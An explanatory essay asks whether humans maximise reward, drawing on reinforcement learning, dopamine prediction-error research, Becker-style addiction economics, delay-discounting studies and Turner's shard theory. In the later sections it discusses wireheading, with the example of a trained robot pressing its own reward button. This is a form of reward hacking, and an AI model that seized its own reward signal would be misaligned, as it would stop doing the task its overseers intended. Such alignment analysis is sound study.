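# Are humans reward maximisers? The evidence from addiction, risk-taking, status and family size

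## What it means to maximise reward

Reward maximisation is a theory of choice in psychology, neuroscience and computer science. It holds that people pick the option they expect to bring the most reward over time. The difficulty is that people make opposite choices. Some take fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, until it kills them, but most never try it. A few climbers free solo, meaning they climb high cliffs without a rope, while the great majority use one. One couple wants no children and another has eight. If all of these people maximise reward, they must differ a great deal in what rewards them or in what reward they expect, and the theory explains nothing unless it limits those differences.

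"Reward" here means a signal, in a brain or a learning program, that strengthens whatever led to it. Money is not reward, though getting money may trigger it. Pleasure is not reward either. It often accompanies reward, but not always.

### How reinforcement learning works

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts in a situation, it receives a number, called the reward, which it learns from. The reward function determines how much reward each act produces in each situation. In a shooting game, the programmer writes this function, which might give 1 for killing an enemy and 0 otherwise. In a person, genes set parts of it, such as hunger and pain, and researchers disagree about what else belongs to it. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an act in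 each situation.

Grabbing the biggest reward on offer at every moment can work out badly, so the theory scores a policy by the sum of all the rewards that follow from it, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. A reward maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected G.

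Two people with the same reward function can both maximise discounted reward perfectly and still make opposite choices, if their discount factors (γ) differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking a drug brings a reward of 10 at once and then a penalty of 1 on each of the next thirty days, while abstaining brings 0 throughout. With γ at 0.5, the discounted penalties add up to about 1, so taking the drug scores about 9 and is the better choice. With γ at 0.95, they add up to almost 15, so taking it scores about −5 and abstaining is better.

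Agents don't know G in advance, so they use a value estimate, which is a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or act. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures performance over the long run, and says that an effective agent chooses by value.

Value estimates improve through prediction errors. After each step the agent compares what it got, plus what it now expects, with what it had predicted:

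δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value estimate for the situation the agent was in, V(s′) the estimate for the situation it has reached, r the reward it got on the way, and δ (delta) the prediction error. The agent then adds a fraction of the error to the old estimate, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where α (alpha) is the learning rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (Hafner, 2016) gives the same rule for estimates of the value of an action in a given situation.

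Suppose someone tries a new bakery, where the pastry gives a reward of 10 and no further reward follows, so V(s′) is 0. If α is 0.1 and the initial estimate is 0, the error on the first visit is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the estimate rises by a tenth of that, to 1. On the second visit the same pastry produces an error of 10 − 1 = 9, and the estimate rises to 1.9. After twenty-two visits the estimate is about 9, and the pastry produces an error of only about 1. If the shop has run out on the next visit, the error is about 0 − 9 = −9, and the estimate drops to about 8.1.

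The term γV(s′) lets learning spread back from a reward to the earlier events that lead to it. Suppose the bakery has a value of 9 for this person, and one morning they smell it from a street they have never walked down. The smell brings no reward, but it leads to the bakery, so with γ at 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1, and the smell begins to acquire value.

Someone who never tries an option never gets the prediction error that would correct their estimate of its reward. The estimate can stay at zero, or wherever hearsay put it, for life. The theory's guarantees therefore depend on exploration. Hafner notes that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, converges on the best policy only if the agent keeps exploring. So a reward learner, meaning an agent whose habits and desires change under the influence of reward, need not be a reward maximiser, because it may never have tried the best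 option available.

Agents can also choose by habit or by planning. With model-free methods, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and repeats them out of habit. With model-based methods, it learns how the environment responds and uses that knowledge to plan, working through the consequences before acting. A commuter takes the usual road out of habit, but when the radio reports that the bridge is shut, the same commuter can plan a different route without first having to sit in the queue. A habit can persist after it stops bringing reward, and planning can steer a person away from an outcome they have never experienced, such as an overdose.

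### Dopamine as a prediction error

Research on dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain use to signal to other cells, connected this engineering work to the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that these neurons carry a prediction error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts the finding that, in macaques, between 55 and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more when a reward, or a cue for one, came unexpectedly. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and their firing did not change when a fully expected one came. In the bakery example, the error is likewise large and positive at first, negative when the pastry is missing, and close to zero once the visits are routine.

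A correlation of this kind could be a coincidence, so the later causal experiments matter more. A rat that has fully learned that one cue predicts food learns nothing about a second cue added alongside it. The formula explains this, since the error is zero when the food is no surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa single out an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in rats in this situation. The rats then did learn about the added cue, as they would have if the food had been a surprise.

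Dudhabhate and Costa call the basic pattern one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect researchers either to improve the framework around it significantly or to abandon it. One problem is that dopamine neurons differ. The pattern is clearest in those that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, a region further forward that is involved in motivation. Many others show nothing like it. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, accepts that these neurons differ but denies that this threatens the fast signal's role in reward learning.

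Dopamine can also track prediction errors that have nothing to do with reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in rats as they learned, without reward, which neutral cue followed which. Release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later errors in predicting reward as well. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, argue that one dopamine signal tracks errors in predicting actions and carries no information about value. If they are right, a rise in dopamine does not by itself show that an animal has received reward.

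A different challenge concerns the learning rate, α. It was simply set at 0.1 in the bakery example, and the standard models also leave the modeller free to choose it. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played thirsty mice a short tone and then gave them sugar water, with a gap of 60 seconds before the next tone for one group and 600 seconds for the other. The mice with short gaps needed 94 pairings on average before they licked in anticipation at the tone, while those with long gaps needed 8.8. Total training time was about the same, so nine in ten of the frequent pairings had added nothing. A modeller can fit this result by giving the two groups different learning rates, but the formula doesn't predict that the rates would differ by a factor of ten.

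Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which an animal learns by searching back from a meaningful event for the cues that came before it, whereas in the standard account it predicts forwards from the cue. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) describe this model in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken an association more when they arrive without a cue than when another cue announces them, and took this as support for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the backward-looking model by suggesting that animals may treat several cues for one reward as a single cue, which would protect the original association. *The phantastic organ* (2026) proposes instead that dopamine encodes confidence in the current plan. An unexpected reward raises that confidence, so in many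 experiments both accounts predict the same firing.

Animals learn from reward, and dopamine plays a part in that learning. But inferring how much reward arrived from a rise in dopamine seems unreliable, and arguments about human drug use and status fairly often make that inference. Most of the direct evidence comes from monkeys and rodents, though Schultz cites human recordings with the same pattern.

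### Five claims that share a name

"People maximise reward" can mean at least five things, and writers often offer evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

1. People learn from reward.
2. People aim at reward.
3. People behave as if they were maximising some function.
4. People maximise pleasure.
5. People maximise fitness, their success in passing on genes.

The dopamine work supports the claim that people learn from reward. This claim predicts that people repeat an act more often after it turns out better than they expected and less often after it turns out worse, and that people with different histories of reward will come to want different things. It doesn't specify what those things are, or whether they ever include the reward signal itself.

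An agent can learn from reward without aiming at it, but the usual language obscures this difference. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* says the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent", which is a natural description for an engineer who chose the reward to get a job done. But the formulas only adjust estimates and policies. An agent that follows its estimates does what has led to reward before, and it could do that while caring about pastries and not about the reward signal.

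Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who doubts that reward learners generally come to pursue reward, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it collects a lot of reward and reliably chooses the reward without the task over the task without the reward. In his example, such an agent would choose the reward signal without pizza over pizza without the signal. The agent need not have any concept of reward, because only its pattern of choices counts. A plainer name for such an agent is a reward seeker.

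If people are reward seekers, anyone who understands that a drug or an electrode delivers the reward signal directly should want it, and only the prospect of losing later reward through illness, arrest or death should hold them back. If they are not, many will refuse even a safe and free supply, because they care about things it would not give them. Everyday choices can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because when people choose food, for example, they get the meal and the signal together. Monkeys and rodents work for bursts of dopamine with no food attached, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the burst would strengthen lever-pressing in any reward learner, whatever it aimed at. It would be more informative to see whether someone who has never experienced the signal, but knows what it does, would give up something they value to get it. Schultz notes that nobody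 has tested humans for dopamine self-stimulation.

Economists usually make a more modest claim, that a person behaves as if they were maximising some function, whether or not anything in the brain computes it. Someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, all in the same mood and with the same information, fails this test because no ranking fits those choices. Schultz reports that monkeys pass it, since they can compare any two options, have no circular preferences, and trade the amount of a reward smoothly against its probability. If the claim holds for people, their choices should be consistent in the same way. The function could be anything, including the number of grandchildren a person has or the metres of rock they climb.

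That freedom is also the claim's weakness. Hafner grants in passing that one can model any behaviour as following a reward function, and adds that simpler principles might underlie it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves a formal version of this problem. Behaviour depends on a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the function into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Consider a man who smokes and says he wants to stop. He may be planning well for a reward function that favours smoking, or badly for one that favours health. He would also act the same way if he were perfectly minimising the negative of the first function. More observations of his smoking will not show which explanation is right, and neither will a preference for the simplest one. Choosing between them requires an assumption about what people want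 or how they go wrong, and that assumption has to come from outside the behaviour. People often agree on who is being irrational, so they presumably share some such assumptions. Still, an as-if account of fentanyl use or free soloing has content only when someone specifies the reward function before looking at the choice.

The claim about pleasure is easier to test. It predicts that when wanting (the pull towards a thing) and liking (the enjoyment of having it) conflict, people will follow the liking. A person who keeps taking a drug that they no longer enjoy and that brings no relief is evidence against the claim. Such drug use is still consistent with the claim that people learn from reward, because a habit can outlast the enjoyment that came with it.

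Natural selection favours fitness without any individual having to aim at it. If people maximised fitness, they would turn money, health and safety into surviving descendants wherever they could. Schultz links reward closely to fitness, partly by definition. He counts money among the rewards that organisms maximise but excludes drugs of abuse, because he says they hijack the reward system without reliably serving welfare or fitness. By that definition, a person who takes fentanyl until it kills them is not maximising reward. If reward is the signal itself, the same person may be maximising it with a very low discount factor, or may only have learned from each dose without maximising anything.

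## The case that people maximise reward

Defenders of reward maximisation claim that one rule of choice produces different lives when people have different circumstances and pasts. The broadest statement of this view is *Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh and two colleagues, who all worked at the AI company DeepMind. The paper hypothesises that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward".

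"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel that only minimises hunger. To do this well, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. It needs no separate goal for memory or social skill. In another example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. A good enough agent might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent quarrying tools or found a pebble company. The evidence from working systems is narrower. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, received a reward only at the end of each game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and it discovered new opening sequences in Go. The same method learned quite different skills in chess.

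People with the same reward function can also learn different things because their surroundings differ. Silver and colleagues point out that an early human born in the Arctic had to learn about ice and polar bears, while one born in Africa had to learn about savannah and lions.

This answers the objection that human life is too varied to come from the pursuit of a single quantity, but it doesn't show that people do pursue one. Silver and colleagues argue from the abilities a good maximiser would need, and people could have acquired those abilities in another way. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, perception or language, and traces the idea partly to *Homo economicus*, the calculating agent of economic theory. The idea does draw on economics, and economists have worked out in much more detail how one rule could lead to opposite choices.

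### The same tastes at different prices

The boldest version of this case is in Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), which assumes that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". If everyone has the same tastes, differences in behaviour must come from prices, incomes and skills. In this theory, people act as if they maximise utility, an economist's measure of how well an outcome satisfies a person's preferences.

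Stigler and Becker's argument relies on an unusual meaning of "price": the money and time a person needs to produce a unit of enjoyment. People want a concert ticket for the enjoyment of music, which they produce from the ticket, an evening and whatever they know about music. An experienced listener gets more enjoyment out of an hour than a novice does, so the price of each unit is lower. As someone listens more, the price falls and they consume more enjoyment. Stigler and Becker therefore explain what looks like an acquired taste for music as a fall in price, with no change in taste.

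Heroin does the reverse, because each use makes later euphoria harder to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's first dose gives 10 units of euphoria. Later a dose gives only 4, but the user still wants almost as much euphoria even though each unit takes more heroin, so they take two doses and get 8 units. Their use has doubled while their euphoria has fallen. Someone else may avoid heroin because they foresee this. Stigler and Becker accept the uncomfortable conclusion that a user who accurately foresaw the harm and went ahead is better off than if somebody had stopped them.

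They explain differences between generations in the same way. When the world changes, older people alter their habits less than younger people do. They have spent decades acquiring skills that suited the old conditions, and have few years left to benefit from new skills.

This theory is better at explaining how a habit grows than who starts one. Stigler and Becker say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. They reject the most obvious explanation, that some people care less about the future. They know of no significant behaviour that this assumption has helped to explain, and they add that the assumption of stable preferences, applied consistently, implies that people don't discount the future at all.

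### How past use raises the payoff of present use

Eleven years later Becker brought discounting back. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that "addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational", meaning that the addict follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. Their model adds a stock, S, that records past use. They write it in continuous time, but in steps it amounts to

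S′ = (1 − d)S + c

where c is the amount consumed now, d is the share of the stock that fades in each period, and S′ is the stock in the next period.

Past use of a harmful drug makes the user worse off, but it also raises the benefit of the next dose. Suppose someone who has never smoked rates an evening at 0 without a cigarette and 1 with one. After ten years of smoking, they rate it at −5 without and −1 with. They are worse off either way, but the cigarette now adds 4 instead of 1.

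A rational user weighs that benefit against the full price, which is the money paid plus the value of the future harm. Past use can raise both the benefit and the full price, and Becker and Murphy count a person as potentially addicted if the benefit rises by more. Impatient people give less weight to future harm, so they are more prone to harmful addictions.

If past use has a strong enough effect on current use, the model contains a tipping point. Suppose a fifth of the stock fades every month. A person with a stock of 10 then has to consume 2 a month to keep it level. If they want only 1.5, the stock shrinks, they want less the next month, and they end up abstaining. A person with a stock of 20 has to consume 4 to keep it level. If they want 5, the stock grows and their use rises until it settles at a high level. Two people with the same tastes, prices and discount factor can therefore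 end up as an abstainer and a heavy user if they start on different sides of the tipping point. The model predicts that strongly addictive goods will have few steady light users, and Becker and Murphy say that cigarettes and cocaine fit this pattern.

In Becker and Murphy's model, a temporary shock can push someone into addiction. Their examples are pressure from other teenagers and the stress of fighting in Vietnam, though they note that most addicted veterans gave up drugs after coming home. They use the same idea to answer critics who say that real addicts are miserable and so can't be maximising anything. They argue that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the drug.

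The theory predicts that news of a future price rise should reduce smoking today, because smokers who look ahead know the habit will become more expensive to keep up. Short-sighted smokers would carry on until the price went up. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, estimated the model for different groups and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports that the earlier evidence for the prediction was very fragile, and tests it more cleanly, using tax rises that American states had passed but not yet brought into force. Cigarette consumption fell after the announcement. Becker and Murphy also cite an estimate that, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking, smoking per head was 34% lower than it would have been without the report.

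Many smokers therefore do look ahead. But someone who simply cared about their lungs or their bank balance would respond to the same news, so these results are stronger evidence against pure short-sightedness than for reward maximisation.

### The argument from planning

The economists' theory doesn't specify what happens in the brain, and some people who work on AI alignment fill this gap with reinforcement learning. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a forum post, proposes that what people call their values are value estimates like those made by the critic, a component of many reinforcement learning programs. In people, the post assigns the critic's job to the dopamine system and some related brain areas, which would rate anything a person can think about, including an abstraction like freedom. The evidence is suggestive at best. Monkeys show a dopamine response when they are about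 to learn how much water is coming, even though knowing won't get them more. The post concedes that nobody has direct data on how this system handles complex or abstract thought.

On this view, people making an important decision imagine what each option would lead to. They compare the imagined outcomes using the critic's prediction of the reward from each, and choose the option with the highest predicted reward. If planning works this way, people who forecast better will also pursue reward more accurately, so the cleverest people should come closest to being reward maximisers.

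People who hold this view admit that humans often don't look like reward maximisers, since some sacrifice their lives for others. They argue that people try to maximise reward but estimate it crudely. Someone making a plan can imagine only a few vivid outcomes and roughly average them, so the thought of abandoning their family can outweigh any number of less vivid pleasures.

One commenter on the post objects that heroin would greatly excite his reward system, yet he doesn't prefer it. The post's author replies that the critic, which rates imagined outcomes, keeps people off heroin. Anyone who thinks the choice through also imagines withdrawal and a life of stealing for the next fix, and the critic rates those badly enough to outweigh the high. If those consequences never come to mind, the decision rests on the prediction that heroin will be wonderful.

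This explains well why a planner would refuse heroin, but it is a weaker argument that planners are reward seekers. People estimate value from experience. Someone whose rewards have always come from food, friends and work may give a low rating to lying alone with an electrode that delivers the reward signal directly. A planner who relied on that estimate would refuse the electrode, and would be wrong about how much reward it brought. The argument works only if people would correct the estimate once they learned what the electrode does, and would then want it. Better forecasting could lead them to correct the estimate, but the dispute is over whether they would then want the electrode.

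### One rule, opposite choices

Suppose that the drug in the earlier invented example still gives a reward of 10 now, but costs 2 in every later period, for ever. The later costs add up to 2γ + 2γ² + 2γ³ + …, which equals 2γ/(1 − γ), so taking the drug scores

10 − 2γ/(1 − γ)

and abstaining scores 0. With γ at 0.8 the costs come to 8 and the drug scores +2. With γ at 0.9 they come to 18 and it scores −8. The choice flips at about 0.83, so a modest difference in patience is enough to separate a user from an abstainer.

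Patience isn't the only thing that can vary. All five people below follow the same rule.

| Person | γ | Reward now | Later cost per period | Believed chance of that cost | Score for taking the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 100% | −8 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 100% | +2 |
| Cara | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 25% | +5.5 |
| Dev | 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 100% | +2 |
| Ed | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 100% | +1 |

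Ana abstains and the other four take the drug. Ben is less patient than she is. Cara thinks she probably won't become addicted, and if she is wrong she will regret a choice that maximised her expected reward. Dev's reward function responds twice as strongly to the drug as Ana's. Ed has the same reward function as Ana, but he has no job to lose, so addiction would do him less harm. Stigler and Becker look for this kind of difference.

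Defenders of the view see this range of behaviour in real life. Some people travel to other countries because drugs are easier to get there. Others use a little for years. A great many abstain, which is consistent with maximising reward because they can't be sure how a drug will affect their health, whether they will be able to stop, or whether they will be arrested.

### Whether steep discounting goes with addiction

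Ben's case is the easiest to check, because psychologists have a standard way to measure impatience. They offer people a series of choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The tendency to mark down the later sum is called delay discounting. *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder* uses a common formula for it:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the later sum, D is the delay, V is the amount the person would find equally good today, and k is how steeply they discount later rewards. Someone with a k of 0.05 per day values 100 dollars in thirty days at 40 dollars today, so they would take 50 dollars today instead. Someone with a k of 0.01 per day values it at about 77 dollars, so they would turn down the 50 and wait.

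This curve doesn't match the theory of reward maximisation, in which each step of delay shrinks value by the same factor γ. If both payments come sixty days later, the first person values the 50 at 12.5 and the 100 at about 18. They now prefer to wait for the 100, but they will switch to the 50 when the sixty days are up. With a constant γ this can't happen, because the extra delay shrinks both sums in the same proportion. So if the curve describes people well, a drinker who swears off alcohol on Monday and drinks on Friday may not be following a consistent plan of the kind Becker and Murphy describe.

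People with addictions do discount more steeply on average. *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use* summarises two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In the first, by MacKillop and colleagues, 74% of the 27 studies of substance use found steeper discounting in the addicted group, but the average effect was small and varied widely between studies. The second, by Amlung and colleagues, also found a small but reliable effect, and discounting was more strongly linked to the severity of people's problems than to how much they used.

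The gap in discounting is larger for patients with alcohol dependence. *The Effects of Citalopram and Thalamic Dopamine D2/3 Receptor Availability on Decision-Making* cites a meta-analytic estimate of about half a standard deviation. If discounting follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen patient would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen non-patient about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The study found no difference between its own groups, but it had only about a 22% chance of detecting one of that size. *Decomposing decision mechanisms* found no significant difference for gains between women with and without a substance use disorder. Impatience seems to be a modest part of the explanation.

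For the theory to hold, impatience must also come before addiction. If drugs make people impatient, steep discounting can't explain how the addiction began. Following the same people over time can help show which came first, but comparing addicts with other people at a single moment can't settle it. *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood* tracked 1,668 people between the ages of 14 and 22. Those who discounted more steeply were more likely to start smoking occasionally, and smoking did not predict later changes in discounting. *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* found that steeper discounting predicted more symptoms of substance use disorder a year later, though the effect was small.

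Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues (2021), in *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions*, note that some studies have found steeper discounting in people with gambling and gaming problems too, though not all have. Because gambling puts no drug in the body, a drug's effect on the brain can't be the whole reason for steeper discounting where it does appear.

So impatience probably does come first, at least in young smokers. But in the smoking study, steep discounting did not predict who would go from occasional to daily smoking, although Becker and Murphy's model implies that impatience should matter for that step too. It is also unclear whether γ is a fixed trait. *Longitudinal Associations Among Socioeconomic Status, Delay Discounting, and Substance Use in Adolescence* reviews studies with conflicting results on whether discounting falls or stays level during the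 teenage years. The questionnaires also use choices about money, and a person who is behind on the rent may take the smaller sum today without being impatient about anything else.

### Whether the theory could fit any choice

Ben, Cara, Dev and Ed all took the drug, and we can use the rule to explain each choice by changing a different number. If any of them had abstained, we could have explained that by changing the number back. As-if accounts have the same weakness. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) similarly calls the thesis of *Reward is enough* "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that its defenders keep pointing to solutions that are merely consistent with it.

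Silver and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that one can induce any behaviour by choosing a suitable reward, such as a reward for each grammatical sentence. But they claim that abilities like language would emerge from the pursuit of some simple reward that isn't defined in terms of those abilities. This claim isn't trivial, but it concerns abilities, so it doesn't help predict whether a given person will use them to get heroin or to avoid it.

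Stigler and Becker have the better reply, because they wrote their theory with this objection in mind. They complain that differences in taste provide "endless degrees of freedom", so they refuse to explain behaviour that way. Every difference in behaviour has to come from prices and incomes, which obey laws of their own. If something becomes more expensive, for instance, people should buy less of it. Under this restriction, they could account for Ed but not for Ben or Dev.

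Becker and Murphy give up some of that discipline. They let people differ in how patient they are, how quickly the effect of past use fades, and how strongly past use affects present use. They also add a term for life events that directly changes the stock, because without it every teenager who had never smoked would start from the same point. Unless someone measures the events beforehand, that term can put anybody on either side of the tipping point. Evidence could therefore prove the theory wrong about how smokers will respond to news of a tax rise, but could hardly prove it wrong about why one teenager started smoking and another didn't.

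## The case that reward forms desires but is not what people pursue

The economists and the planning theorists both treat reward, or something like it, as what people pursue. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues instead that reward changes a person's habits and desires, and the person then pursues what they have come to want, such as pizza or a friend's company. He writes mainly about AI systems but takes many of his examples from people. He thinks the same process explains why people usually don't want to wirehead, meaning to trigger their own reward directly, for instance through an electrode in the brain.

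Two reward maximisers with the same reward function, prospects and patience should make the same choice once they have the same information. If reward has merely shaped two people's desires, they may still choose differently. For example, if one found music rewarding as a child and the other football, each may keep wanting their own pastime even after learning that the alternative would bring more reward.

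### What reward strengthens

Turner's main example is someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite. Researchers call this step credit assignment. The person might have thought that it would be fun to see friends, or that the pizza shop is nearby. None of these thoughts was about reward. The next time this person is hungry near the shop, the same thoughts come more readily.

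Someone else might have spent the walk thinking about how strongly the pizza would activate their reward circuits. Reward would strengthen that thought too, and after enough such meals they might start choosing things for the sake of reward. Turner accepts this as a route to reward seeking. But even this person had to think about where the shop was, so reward would also strengthen ordinary thoughts about the world.

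His argument is easiest to see in REINFORCE, one of the algorithms he has in mind. After the agent acts, the algorithm changes the agent's settings by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ (theta) stands for the settings, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses act a in situation s. The last term, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in which to move the settings to make that act more likely. As before, α is the learning rate and G is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. Reward only determines how far and in which direction the settings move. The agent doesn't have to perceive or estimate it. Once training stops, the agent keeps acting in the same way without any reward.

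Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the ordinary word makes reward sound like something anybody would want. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. The robot works out that the button changes its habits. If it pressed the button itself, it would become a robot that presses buttons. But training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, so Turner sees no reason why it would want to become one.

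We might expect the robot to have learned early on to think "putting rubbish away brings reward, so I'll do it". Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room could just as well have learned to think about the blue walls, which were also there every time. This comparison seems weak, because the walls stay blue whatever the robot does, so thinking about them wouldn't help it earn reward. Thinking about reward would help whenever tidying up went unrewarded or the robot could get reward without tidying up.

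He concedes part of this elsewhere in the essay. If an agent trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task could strengthen thoughts about reward, while only the mazes would strengthen thoughts about mazes. He adds that the same training would equally favour an agent that simply does each task. Still, a human life contains at least as much variety, so the concession matters for people too.

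Another common argument is that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that natural selection favoured fitness but did not produce people who aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always goes along with it. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then equally favours agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want red things. So knowing that reward trained someone doesn't show whether they want reward.

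### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, extended this idea into shard theory, an account of human values. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions, formed by past reward and activated by particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was working, uses the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates the brain's reward circuits, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. After many smiles, the person has a general pull towards friendship that the right situations activate.

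People have many shards, and these can conflict. Someone choosing between the gym and the pub may be drawn to one by a desire for fitness and to the other by a desire for company, each formed on different past occasions. According to the theory, they follow whichever desire is stronger at that moment, rather than adding up the expected reward from each option. They may choose differently the next evening because a friend has just phoned.

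In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment, Pope set out the theory's assumptions about the brain. Genes build simple reward circuits, which respond to things like sugar, and a brain that constantly learns to predict what it will sense next. They install few complex behaviours directly. Anything that reliably predicts reward, like the smell of the bakery, becomes rewarding itself, so people can come to desire things very different from the few that brought reward at birth.

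The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that twins raised apart have many similar preferences. Pope accepts this, and his starting guess for any behavioural trait is that genes and environment matter about equally. He thinks genes affect behaviour mostly through the reward function. A child whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar, for example, will probably grow up liking sweets. For religious behaviour, he suggests that genes might affect how rewarding people find awe, but he admits this is one of the harder cases to explain.

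Pope describes an experiment on rats that is harder to reconcile with the theory. Researchers sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected them with a compound that imitates the effects of severe salt deprivation, the rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt from it, although their only experience of it had been unpleasant. If desires came only from past reward, the rats should have stayed away.

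Pope's explanation is that the genes install a predictor that learns which cues signal salt, and a rule that makes those cues attractive when the body needs salt. He doesn't think this is very different from reinforcement learning. But the rats wanted the salt before it had ever rewarded them, so shard theory explains the origin of most desires at best.

### Why a large reward can change nothing

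Some learning methods guarantee that an agent will end up maximising reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value estimate for every situation, and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. If cocaine were extremely rewarding but existed only on the other side of the world, then after enough passes, getting on the plane would have a high value too, and the agent would fly there to take the drug. Turner points out that learning does not force people to do this, because the conditions for the guarantee don't hold in real life. One condition is that the agent tries every possible act at least once, which would soon kill it.

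An agent that doesn't plan and has a 0.001 chance of trying a drug on any given day has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, chance of going 100 days without trying it. If it never tries the drug in that time, the drug has no effect on it, whether a dose would have brought a reward of 10 or 10,000. The size of the reward matters a great deal once the agent tries the drug. Under the learning rule from the bakery example, with a learning rate of 0.1, one dose with a reward of 10,000 raises the estimate from 0 to 1,000, compared with an estimate of about 9 for the bakery.

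But at the same daily rate, this agent has only about a 2.6% chance of getting through ten years without a dose, and practically no chance of getting through fifty. Most people never try fentanyl, so their daily chance must be far lower. If it were one in a million, about 98% of people would get through fifty years without a dose. For some people the chance may be that low because nobody offers them the drug, but others have plenty of opportunities and keep turning them down.

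Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, writes that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's.) Turner explains the refusal to wirehead in much the same way. Someone who cares about dogs can foresee that an electrode would make them stop caring about dogs, and their present love of dogs gives them a reason to refuse it.

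This reason differs from the one in the planning argument, where people refuse heroin because of the misery it would bring. Someone protecting their present desires should refuse even a safe and free supply, because the drug would make them stop visiting their children and not mind. Real heroin is dangerous enough that both reasons lead people to refuse it, so most people's refusal doesn't favour Turner's explanation.

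His guess about a safer choice partly counts against his view. He thinks that most people, if offered either pizza without pleasure or the pleasure without pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry and needed the calories. He doesn't think pleasure is the same thing as the brain's prediction error, so this isn't quite a choice of reward over pizza. Still, he infers that people usually care a little about their own experiences. He also grants that some people care strongly about reward itself, though he denies that it is the main thing most people want.

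### Learners that plan

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust a learner's habits without planning ahead. The essay still includes the claim that its main lessons apply more generally, although Turner expects the kind of learner to affect which desires develop.

The limit matters because people plan. Someone who has never taken fentanyl can read about its effects, so the drug's reward can influence their choice before they have tried it.

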